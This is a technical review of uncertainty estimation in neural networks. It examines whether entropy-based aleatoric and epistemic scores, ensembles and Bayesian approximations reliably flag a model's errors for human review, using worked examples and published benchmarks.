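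Young uses this to prove that two common definitions conflict. The whole bit is epistemic if epistemic uncertainty means mutual information, but none of it is if the term means uncertainty that more training data would remove, at least when the added data is of the same kind. Rare cases cause nearly the same problem. If one training example in 10,000 came from the second region, a set of 5,000 examples would contain none from that region about 61% of the time.

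### The usual scores as estimates

Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the aleatoric score is the model's best estimate, under squared error, of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. The epistemic score is the corresponding estimate of how much the entropy would fall. Both results assume that the data would eventually identify one setting of the parameters.

They tested the epistemic score's accuracy in two simple settings, tosses of a fair coin and draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. They used conjugate models, which allow exact Bayesian calculations and were certain to converge to the truth eventually, so any error came from having too little data. With 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, and 50 repeats of each, they compared the score with the true long-run fall in entropy and with the information that one more real observation would give, on average,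 about the model's parameters. The score was a poor estimate of the long-run fall when data were scarce, and it tracked the information gain from one more observation more closely. Both errors shrank as data accumulated.

For a learner that starts with a uniform belief about the coin, the values in bits are easy to work out.

| Tosses of a fair coin | Epistemic score | True average gain from next toss | True long-run fall in entropy |
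|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a head) | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 10 (5 heads) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 100 (50 heads) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |

After one head, the learner gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. Its scores imply that the entropy will eventually fall from 0.92 to 0.72 bits. Because the coin is fair, the entropy will actually rise to 1 bit. The estimate is wrong because the learner uses its own beliefs to simulate future tosses, and those beliefs rest on a single toss.

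In the active-learning tests that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, choosing training examples by the epistemic score produced better models than choosing by the total score, although the total was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall. They suggest that the one-step gain matters more here because active learning gathers only a few labels at a time. They don't claim this holds everywhere, and the epistemic score's advantage over the total was small in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier.

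An alarm needs to estimate something else, which is how wrong the model is likely to be on the case in front of it.

### Why a low score is not a guarantee

The total score can be read as an estimate of the model's actual loss. Let $\bar q$ be the model's averaged prediction and $p$ the true distribution. The expected log loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[-\log_2 \bar q(Y)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar q),$$

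while the total score is $H(\bar q)$. The two are equal if the prediction is correct, but otherwise they can be far apart. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a scan is clear, and 60% of such scans really are. Its total score is 0.08 bits, but its expected loss is 2.67 bits.

Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that "uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model". They recommend checking predictions against an outside reference, such as an expert or a sensor, while noting that the reference may be wrong too. For the hospital, this means comparing the model's scores with its errors on scans whose diagnoses later became known.

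### Growing certain of a false answer

A model's beliefs are especially unreliable when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens when Bayes' rule is applied to such a model. Under standard conditions, as data accumulate, belief still concentrates on the setting closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that setting may be far from the truth. The width of the remaining belief also stops matching how much the estimate would vary between datasets, so a 95% interval may not have 95% coverage. More data reduces the influence of a bad starting belief but generally can't repair a wrong model.

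For example, suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 40% or a 60% chance of landing heads, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 100 tosses, an excess of ten heads or ten tails is typical, which gives odds of 58 to 1 for one of the two biases. In 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 is typical, and the odds are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. The learner becomes almost certain of a false answer, and which one depends on chance. Its epistemic score falls from 0.03 bits to almost zero.

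Biologists have met a similar problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008) describes an analysis of how Bayesian methods can become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree when they have a lot of data and the candidate trees are almost equally good or bad.

Misspecification can also move uncertainty from the epistemic score to the aleatoric score. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, and patients whose scans show a certain bright spot have a tumour 90% of the time on the old scanner and 10% of the time on the new one. Nine in ten scans with the spot come from the new scanner. A model that can't take the scanner into account will learn the average rate, 18%. After 10,000 of these scans, its epistemic score is below 0.0001 bits and its aleatoric score is 0.68 bits, although the true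 noise on either scanner is 0.47 bits. On scans from the old scanner, it gives "no tumour" a probability of 82%, although 90% of those patients have one. A trigger based on the epistemic score would not flag any of these scans.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that this is a general weakness of methods based on second-order distributions. These methods measure how much predictions vary, but not their *bias*, the systematic gap between the average prediction and the truth. Bias makes the epistemic score too low for how little the model knows, and can make the aleatoric score too high. They trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, so their predictions there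 were wrong, yet the ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low and its aleatoric estimate was too high.

A large enough network could represent this curve, so the problem can occur without misspecification in the strict sense. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the bias to *regularization*, the restrictions that training places on a network to keep it from fitting noise. Their example uses variances instead of entropies, but the entropy scores also measure only the predictions and their spread.

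Some statistical methods try to keep belief from becoming too narrow. One that Jewson describes raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the data count for less and leaves the belief wider. But a single power can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes choosing the belief whose averaged prediction is best. For the fair coin, that would be an even mix of 40% and 60%, which gives heads its correct probability of 50%. The epistemic score would then stay at 0.03 bits instead of falling to zero. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) finds that adjustments to Bayes' rule don't always fix miscalibrated uncertainty when the model is wrong.

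### Definitions that contradict each other

In the scanner example, the aleatoric score exceeds the true noise by 0.21 bits. Researchers disagree about whether this excess is aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought on the two terms and argue that several contradict each other. One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class, given infinite data. By that definition the 0.21 bits are aleatoric, because a model that ignores the scanner can never remove them. Another school counts only the real spread of outcomes for each input as aleatoric, which makes the 0.21 bits epistemic, because a better model would remove them. Someone who labels the excess aleatoric may not try to build that better model.

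Kirchhof and colleagues find similar conflicts over epistemic uncertainty. One is the dispute from the previous section over the two-headed or two-tailed coin, where some schools say the uncertainty is maximal and others say there is almost none. Another school measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data, so the learner's belief about the coin doesn't determine the uncertainty.

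Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty becomes unstable when a system can ask questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country, and two release dates are equally likely. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. If the chatbot has to answer immediately, nothing can reduce this uncertainty, so it counts as aleatoric. If the chatbot can ask which country the user means, the reply would remove the uncertainty, so it counts as epistemic. Once the chatbot stops asking questions, any remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric again. They adapted this argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two engineers who concluded in 2009 that the labels record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

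These examples show that the labels are incomplete unless we state what can change. They don't show that the underlying quantities are incoherent, since everyone in the film example can agree that the uncertainty is 1 bit now and would be zero after the reply.

### Two attempts to rebuild the split

Two papers from 2026 keep the entropy formula but add a term to it. The subjective risk decomposition of Alamri and colleagues, from the previous section, adds the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth. For scans from the old scanner, this gap is 2.07 bits, compared with an aleatoric score of 0.68 and an epistemic score near zero. Almost all of the problem is in the term that the usual split leaves out. Jiménez and colleagues would call this gap a missing part of epistemic uncertainty, while Alamri and colleagues regard it as a check against reality and not as uncertainty. An overseer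 can't calculate the gap either way, so the disagreement makes little practical difference to them.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide the aleatoric score instead. They assume that the user has a precise intent $z$ that the question expresses only partly. For entropy, their decomposition is

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid z,\theta)\big]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; z \mid \theta)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

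The specification term is the expected benefit of learning what the user meant. In the film example, if the model knows both release dates, the whole bit of uncertainty belongs to this term. The ordinary split would count it as aleatoric, which would not show that a clarifying question could help. High specification uncertainty suggests asking for clarification, high epistemic uncertainty suggests improving the model, and high residual aleatoric uncertainty suggests declining to answer.

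Vashurin and colleagues used two datasets to test whether the specification term detects underspecified questions. One contained 1,000 pairs, each made up of an intact question and a damaged version of it. The other contained 1,141 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions. The AUROCs below are for a small model from Google's open Gemma family.

| Score | Damaged questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
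| Specification | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary aleatoric | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary epistemic | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary total | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The new term was the best detector on both datasets. Its lead was small on damaged questions, where the ordinary total did almost as well with a mixed group of models (AUROC 0.78 against 0.79). The gain was more useful on naturally ambiguous questions because the ordinary scores there were close to guessing, but the new term's AUROC of 0.66 still leaves many mistakes.

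This decomposition doesn't solve the problem of bias either. In its ideal form, the epistemic term is the full gap between the truth and the model's prediction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar q)$, which is 1.79 bits for the old scanner. Since nobody knows $p$, Vashurin and colleagues replace this gap with ordinary mutual information, which is almost zero for that scanner. They also estimate the other two terms from the model's beliefs, so specification uncertainty will be low when the model is wrongly confident about what the user meant.

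### Why keep the distinction

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defends the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by making it relative to the experiments available. It defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce, where an experiment can be anything from collecting training data to asking the user a question. The uncertainty in a coin toss is normally aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic for someone who can measure the coin's motion in the air. On this definition, the uncertainty that a clarifying question would remove is epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues call the same quantity part of aleatoric uncertainty because they hold the wording of the user's original question fixed. The two papers agree on the mathematics and on when asking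 would help.

Researchers in other fields use the terms in a similar way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty a decision about where to stop refining an analysis. It adds a third category, *ontological uncertainty*, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. The hospital model's failure to account for the scanner belongs in this category, and the entropy scores have no term for it.

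Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms help explain a method's general purpose and choose training data, if authors define them exactly. For a trigger, the relevant experiment is asking the overseer. The hospital can call a scan's uncertainty reducible if the radiologist's answer would lower the expected loss from the decision. That depends on how often the radiologist is right about such scans, so two hospitals using the same model could reasonably send different scans for review.

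## Experiments on image classifiers: do the two scores come apart?

Researchers can test the entropy split by changing one thing, such as the amount of training data or the sharpness of the images, and seeing which score moves. They don't first have to agree on what the two kinds of uncertainty are. Wimmer and colleagues followed their mathematical objections with experiments of this kind. They drew plausible predictions from an ensemble of ten networks and, separately, from a Laplace approximation with ten samples. Their main datasets, each with ten classes, were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures). They ran every experiment three times and averaged each score over all the test images.

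### More data, blurrier images and new shapes

In the first experiment, the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images. Wimmer and colleagues expected, based on their argument about ideal measures, that the total and epistemic scores would start high and fall, and that the aleatoric score would rise towards the true noise.

The total and epistemic scores generally fell, but in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric score also started high and fell. The epistemic score was mostly low from the start, even for networks that were trained on very few images and made many mistakes. The Laplace approximation on the digits came closest to what the researchers expected.

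The aleatoric score can fall even when the formula is working correctly. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform belief about a coin that in fact has two heads. Its aleatoric score is 0.72 bits before the first toss and 0.36 bits after ten heads, and it approaches zero as the heads continue, although the coin never had any noise. This happens because the score is an average over the coins that the learner still considers plausible, and at first many of those are noisy. The expected rise applies to ideal measures, and the entropy scores are not ideal in that sense. The fall still matters for a trigger, because when a network has too little data, some of its ignorance is counted in the aleatoric score, and a trigger based on the epistemic score can miss it.

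The researchers then reduced the resolution of the images. At 10% of the original resolution, a picture has only 3 × 3 pixels. They expected the aleatoric score to rise, and the epistemic score to rise somewhat, because classes are harder to tell apart in blurred images. The aleatoric score rose, but the epistemic score stayed almost constant and very low, even when accuracy fell sharply. The Laplace approximation on the digits was again an exception. Its epistemic score rose at the lowest resolutions, while its aleatoric score stayed small and fell as the resolution dropped from 10% to 5%. A low epistemic score is defensible here, since a network trained on plenty of blurred images can learn how ambiguous they are.

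The last experiment is closest to an overseer's problem. Wimmer and colleagues trained the networks to separate tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them near-squares, which fall between the two classes, and random polygons with three to five corners, which belong to neither.

| New shapes | Score expected to rise | Ensemble | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-squares | Aleatoric | Roughly as expected | Mostly epistemic |
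| Polygons | Epistemic | Both | Almost only epistemic |

Both methods gave the polygons a higher total score, so a trigger based on the total could have worked with either method. A trigger based on the epistemic score would have behaved differently with each. With the ensemble, part of the increase was in the aleatoric score. With the Laplace approximation, the epistemic score also rose for the near-squares, so it didn't separate a new kind of shape from a borderline case of a familiar one. The Laplace total for polygons was also about five times the ensemble's, so a threshold that suits one method wouldn't suit the other.

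Even within one method, the scores depended on network design. The ensemble's aleatoric score fell considerably when each member had more capacity, although the noise in the images was the same. Wimmer and colleagues concluded that the total score gave fairly sensible results, but that splitting it into two parts often gave results that looked implausible.

### Nineteen methods on the same images

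Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split on a larger scale, comparing nineteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so their entropy can be split into aleatoric and epistemic scores. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

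Some correlation between the two scores is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones. A network is therefore trained on fewer ambiguous photographs, and both kinds of uncertainty are higher for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using images that several people had labelled. They treated the entropy of each image's labels as its true aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlation between this entropy and the methods' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They attributed the rest of the correlation between the two scores to the formulas that split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

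The figure of 0.45 may be too low. A few labels per image give only a coarse measure of ambiguity, with many ties, and such measurement error usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The epistemic estimates also leave out bias. When Mucsányi and colleagues measured bias separately, its rank correlation with the annotators' disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10. If bias counts as epistemic uncertainty, as Jiménez and colleagues argue, the correlation between true epistemic uncertainty and true ambiguity is higher than 0.45. However, the ImageNet values are still well below 0.78.

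The benchmark also tested each score on the task meant for the other. The epistemic score was notably good at ranking images by how much annotators disagreed about them, and the aleatoric score was almost always better than the epistemic score at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs.

### The detector that had practised on the test

For the detection test, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and corrupted photographs. The corruptions come in five levels of severity, and the main test used level two, which reduced the networks' accuracy by 27%. The best detector was the Mahalanobis method, which doesn't use entropy. It records the average internal activations $\mu_c$ of a trained network for each class $c$, along with their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary. For a new image with activations $f(x)$, it finds the distance to the nearest class average:

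$$d(x) = \min_c \, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The method does this in several layers of the network. It uses a set of clean and corrupted images to learn how much weight to give each layer. In the benchmark, these corrupted images had severity level two, the same as in the test, and no other method trained on such a mixture. At level three, the advantage had already disappeared. A related method that also measures how typical the activations are, but doesn't train on corrupted images, was the worst detector at level two, with an AUROC of 0.675.

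The Mahalanobis distances did not correlate with annotator disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the distances and the entropy of an ordinary single network, so two useful scores can be nearly independent on ImageNet. But these two scores are not components of a single entropy, and the distances need examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. The distances also failed to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones on clean photographs.

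If an overseer reviews the 10% of images with the highest scores, the correlation between the two scores affects how many images both would select. The table shows this overlap under the simplifying assumption that the scores, after rescaling, follow a joint bell curve.

| Pair of scores on ImageNet | Rank correlation | Images selected by both |
|---|---|---|
| Most correlated entropy scores | 0.99 | 91% |
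| Least correlated entropy scores | 0.78 | 56% |
| Highest estimate of unavoidable correlation | 0.45 | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance and ordinary entropy | 0.15 | 15% |

When the correlation between the two scores is 0.99, splitting the entropy makes little difference to what the overseer sees. At a correlation of 0.78, almost half of the images they select differ, so the choice of score still matters. The correlation doesn't show which selection is better.

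The benchmark's results were better for detecting wrong answers. On clean ImageNet photographs, most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network's own confidence. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting wrong answers hardly changed for any method except Mahalanobis. But an overseer with a fixed review budget could still miss most of the errors. If three quarters of the answers are wrong and the overseer can check one in ten, even a perfect ranking catches only about 13% of the errors.

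On CIFAR-10, error detection got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied training images may explain why the results differ between the two datasets. The ranking of methods also differed substantially between the datasets on nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks. A method's success on small images is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on larger photographs, and even weaker evidence about how it will do on medical scans.

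### Is the correlation a fault?

Researchers have since questioned whether a high correlation shows that the split has failed. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, its real aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rise together. Accurate estimates of the two would then be highly correlated as well.

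Paplhám and colleagues propose testing epistemic estimates against *regret*, which is a model's loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor. Under log loss, mutual information is the model's estimate of its regret. Nobody can calculate regret from one label per image, so they compared fourteen methods on datasets in which many people had labelled each image. The regret test ranked the methods very differently from tests of active learning and of detecting unfamiliar images. Some methods were near the top in one test and near the bottom in another. Each test gave a stable ranking when they repeated it with new random seeds, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

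Human labels are still only a sample of the truth. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided this problem by generating the outcomes. They took inputs from 13 real data tables, used a randomly drawn function to produce the outcomes, and added a known amount of noise. They could then calculate which functions were still plausible after a given training sample, and so how much true uncertainty remained for each input. Because the outcomes were numbers, the study used variances instead of entropies and doesn't test the entropy formula directly.

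Across seventeen methods, the aleatoric estimates had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true values, and the epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69. The true noise and the true spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with each other. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks were slightly less correlated, at 0.36, while those from one method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00.

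Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, concluded that the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark had suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty means the spread of plausible functions. When it also includes the error of the model's actual prediction, the correlation between the ensemble's two estimates was 0.10 higher than it should have been. Every method tracked the spread better than it tracked this fuller measure, which supports the objection that disagreement leaves out bias.

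*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) evaluates twenty combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on three medical datasets for image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It describes coupled estimates as common in practice and notes that disagreement can vanish in larger networks, which brings the total score closer to the aleatoric one.

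### Training the two scores separately

Two studies of text classifiers report a much clearer separation. Both use *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict attributes that a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predict the final label from these attributes.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) takes its epistemic and aleatoric estimates from different parts of the model. Five small prediction heads estimate the probability of each attribute. The range of their predictions forms a credal set, and the variance is the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree.

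On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. When the researchers removed the separate output, this correlation fell to 0.356, while the epistemic estimate's correlation with errors, only about 0.3, barely changed. The improvement therefore came from training on the annotators' disagreement, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't do.

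They also divided the reviews at the median of each estimate and measured the model's accuracy in each group.

| | Low aleatoric estimate | High aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Low epistemic estimate** | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| **High epistemic estimate** | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower when the epistemic estimate was high, whether the aleatoric estimate was low or high. It was slightly higher when the aleatoric estimate was high. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend that humans check the reviews with a low epistemic and a high aleatoric estimate, because people may legitimately disagree about them. This is a reasonable way to settle contested cases, but it doesn't suit an overseer who wants to catch errors, because the model is already most accurate on this group.

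*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) trained both estimates directly. One output learned to predict the size of the model's own errors, and the other the entropy of the human labels or, for questions, of the possible answers. The two outputs shared no trainable weights and received different features from a fixed language model. Across five text datasets, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for four standard methods, including deep ensembles and semantic entropy.

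Part of this difference came from a training penalty on correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was still only 0.12 to 0.23, so separate training accounted for most of the difference. The error-detection results are more informative than the low correlation, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the other score. The epistemic output's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 on the five datasets, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for deep ensembles. On one set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.76 for the least ambiguous to 0.65 for the most ambiguous, while semantic entropy's fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

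These studies show that two estimates can carry different information when people supply a separate training target for each. They don't support splitting an entropy, because neither design gets its estimates that way. The second study's epistemic output is an error predictor trained on labelled examples. Like the classifier, it has to extrapolate on text unlike those examples, and the main results don't cover this case.

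### Choosing what counts as unfamiliar

In all these experiments, the researchers knew part of the correct split in advance. Annotators can show roughly how ambiguous an image is, and a researcher who generates the outcomes knows the noise exactly. Even the known part depends on the choice of model and inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the entropy split a modelling convention.

Unfamiliarity depends even more on the experimenter, who has to choose some polygons or a level of blur to represent everything that the model hasn't seen. Paplhám and colleagues make this dependence explicit. The best possible detector for such a test ranks each input $x$ by

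$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common the input is in the unfamiliar set than in the familiar one. Neither the model's predictions nor its errors appear in this ratio. Suppose photographs taken in fog make up 1% of the familiar images. If they make up 20% of one researcher's unfamiliar set, the ratio is 20 and a good detector should flag them. If another researcher's unfamiliar set consists mostly of drawings and only 0.1% of it is fog, the ratio is 0.1 and a good detector should let them pass. The model knows exactly as much about fog in both tests.

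Wizgall and colleagues found that the choice can reverse a ranking. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Red wines are far from white wines on these measurements, so distance from the training data alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The two methods that had come closest to the true uncertainty in the main experiment also scored 0.98, and an ensemble of neural networks scored 0.97.

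The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both colours could separate them with an AUROC of 0.95. But the ensemble was now the best of the seventeen methods with only 0.67, and the two methods that had scored highest before fell to 0.53 and 0.55, close to guessing. A hospital that tested its trigger on scans from a very different machine could likewise get high scores, then much lower ones when patients arrived with familiar features in a new combination.

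## Why a model can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1 over the classes in its training data. A network that has learned only cats and dogs must divide its probability between those two, even when the picture shows an aeroplane. It could give each class 50%, which would raise the entropy, but ordinary training doesn't push it to do so, because every training picture shows a cat or a dog. If the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network can give one of them a probability near 1, and the low entropy then gives the overseer no warning.

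### Confidence that grows with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of networks becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each.

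Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that extends to infinity and stays there. In that region the network's raw score for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, so the gap between the top class $k$ and any other class $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

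The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The odds between two classes equal $e$ raised to the gap, so the top class's probability approaches 1 as $\alpha$ increases. The argument requires only that no two classes have the same slopes $v$ in a region, which is true of almost any trained network. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, delays the effect but doesn't prevent it.

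The theorem applies to a table of laboratory results, but not directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. If a program records every laboratory value in micrograms instead of milligrams, each number becomes a thousand times too large, and a ReLU network may become almost certain of its diagnosis.

Each member of an ensemble becomes certain in this way, so the aleatoric score approaches zero and the other scores depend only on which class each member predicts. The epistemic score is 0.97 bits if three of five networks predict one class and two predict another, and zero if all five predict the same class.

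Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proposed placing a bell curve over the network's weights, as the Laplace approximation does. For two classes, let $m$ be the average gap between the raw scores and $s$ its standard deviation across the plausible weights. The averaged probability of the top class is then approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

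Far from the data, $m$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the fraction levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this happens even when only the last layer's weights follow a bell curve. The table gives the confidence for an input with an average gap of 1, assuming that the gap and its standard deviation scale exactly with the input.

| Input multiplied by | Ordinary network | $s = 0.5$ at the start | $s = 2$ at the start |
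|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 96% | 69% |

The middle column shows that the guarantee may be of little use. Confidence stays below 100%, but 96% would still not set off most alarms. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) also notes that the limit need not be close to an even split. A broader distribution over the weights lowers the limit, but also makes the network less confident on familiar inputs.

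### Members that are wrong together

An ensemble can warn an overseer only if its members disagree. Networks with the same training data and design tend to rely on the same features, which may work for the known classes but mislead every network on a new one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed that its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Training didn't require the network to tell cats from dogs, since any feature that separates cats from vehicles was enough. The same would be true of a second network trained on the same pictures, so both could label a dog a cat.

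*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this kind of agreement in models that process graphs, such as road networks. The ensemble members started from different random weights but converged on nearly the same predictions. They still agreed on shifted data, where their errors grew, and using the ensemble improved the log loss on that data by less than 3%.

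Training can also remove an ensemble's disagreement without reducing its ignorance. Young tested this with a noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, in which labels in the unseen region match the bit 90% of the time. The ideal epistemic score is 0.53 bits, however much data comes from the other region. In ensembles of eight small networks, the score fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every network learned to predict 50/50, the best single prediction. The total score would still reveal the uncertainty, but a trigger based on the epistemic score would miss it.

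This result assumes that training pushes every network towards one best prediction, as when a network trains on many simulated problems. Young also analysed linear models with more parameters than training examples, which are closer to an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset. Training never changes the weights in directions that the examples don't cover, so the ensemble members keep their random starting values there and disagree about inputs that use those directions. Disagreement therefore rises on unfamiliar inputs, but its size depends on the starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance of the predictions, even with the same training data, but doesn't change how inputs rank by variance.

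Ensemble members that share part of their training disagree even less. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models that started as one model and then continued separately on the same remaining text in different orders. Members that share a fraction $r$ of their training lose approximately $0.857\,r^{0.445}$ of the disagreement found between fully separate models. Those that separate halfway through lose 63% of it, and those that separate with a tenth of training left lose about 82%. Building an ensemble by adding small trainable modules (LoRA) to one late checkpoint takes little compute, but it reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

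*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares language models from different vendors. The vendors train their models separately, but the models have the same general architecture and may have learned from much of the same web text, so they can still make the same mistakes.

### Why disagreement shrinks as models grow

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Kirsch identified another reason for low epistemic scores, which applies even when individual networks disagree strongly. Suppose there are several ensembles of $M$ networks each. Let $\theta$ be a network picked at random from all of them and $E$ the ensemble that it belongs to. The disagreement among all the networks splits into two parts:

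$$I(Y;\theta) = \underbrace{I(Y;E)}_{\text{between ensembles}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid E)}_{\text{within ensembles}} .$$

As $M$ grows, each ensemble's averaged prediction converges to the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. That average is the same for every ensemble, so $I(Y;E)$ falls to zero. The disagreement within each ensemble instead approaches that of the whole population of networks.

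When disagreements are small, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of the predictions. Averaging $M$ independent predictions divides that variance by $M$, so the mutual information across ensembles falls roughly as $1/M$. Suppose each network is equally likely to be certain that a picture shows a cat or certain that it shows a dog. The mutual information is 1 bit across many single networks, 0.22 bits across many ensembles of four, and about 0.05 bits across many ensembles of sixteen.

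The total score is 1 bit throughout, so a trigger based on it would still fire. The missing epistemic uncertainty has moved to the aleatoric score because each ensemble's own prediction is now close to 50/50. Alamri and colleagues describe this absorption of disagreement into entropy.

Kirsch tested the effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using street-view house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images. The networks are Wide-ResNet-28-1 according to the text and training details, though they are labelled ResNet-50 in one caption. Kirsch compared 24 single networks with 12 pairs, 8 groups of three and so on, up to 2 groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the epistemic scores on the house numbers clustered near zero and the AUROC for detecting them fell slightly. Kirsch considers the drop large enough to cancel the advantage of the best methods over simple baselines.

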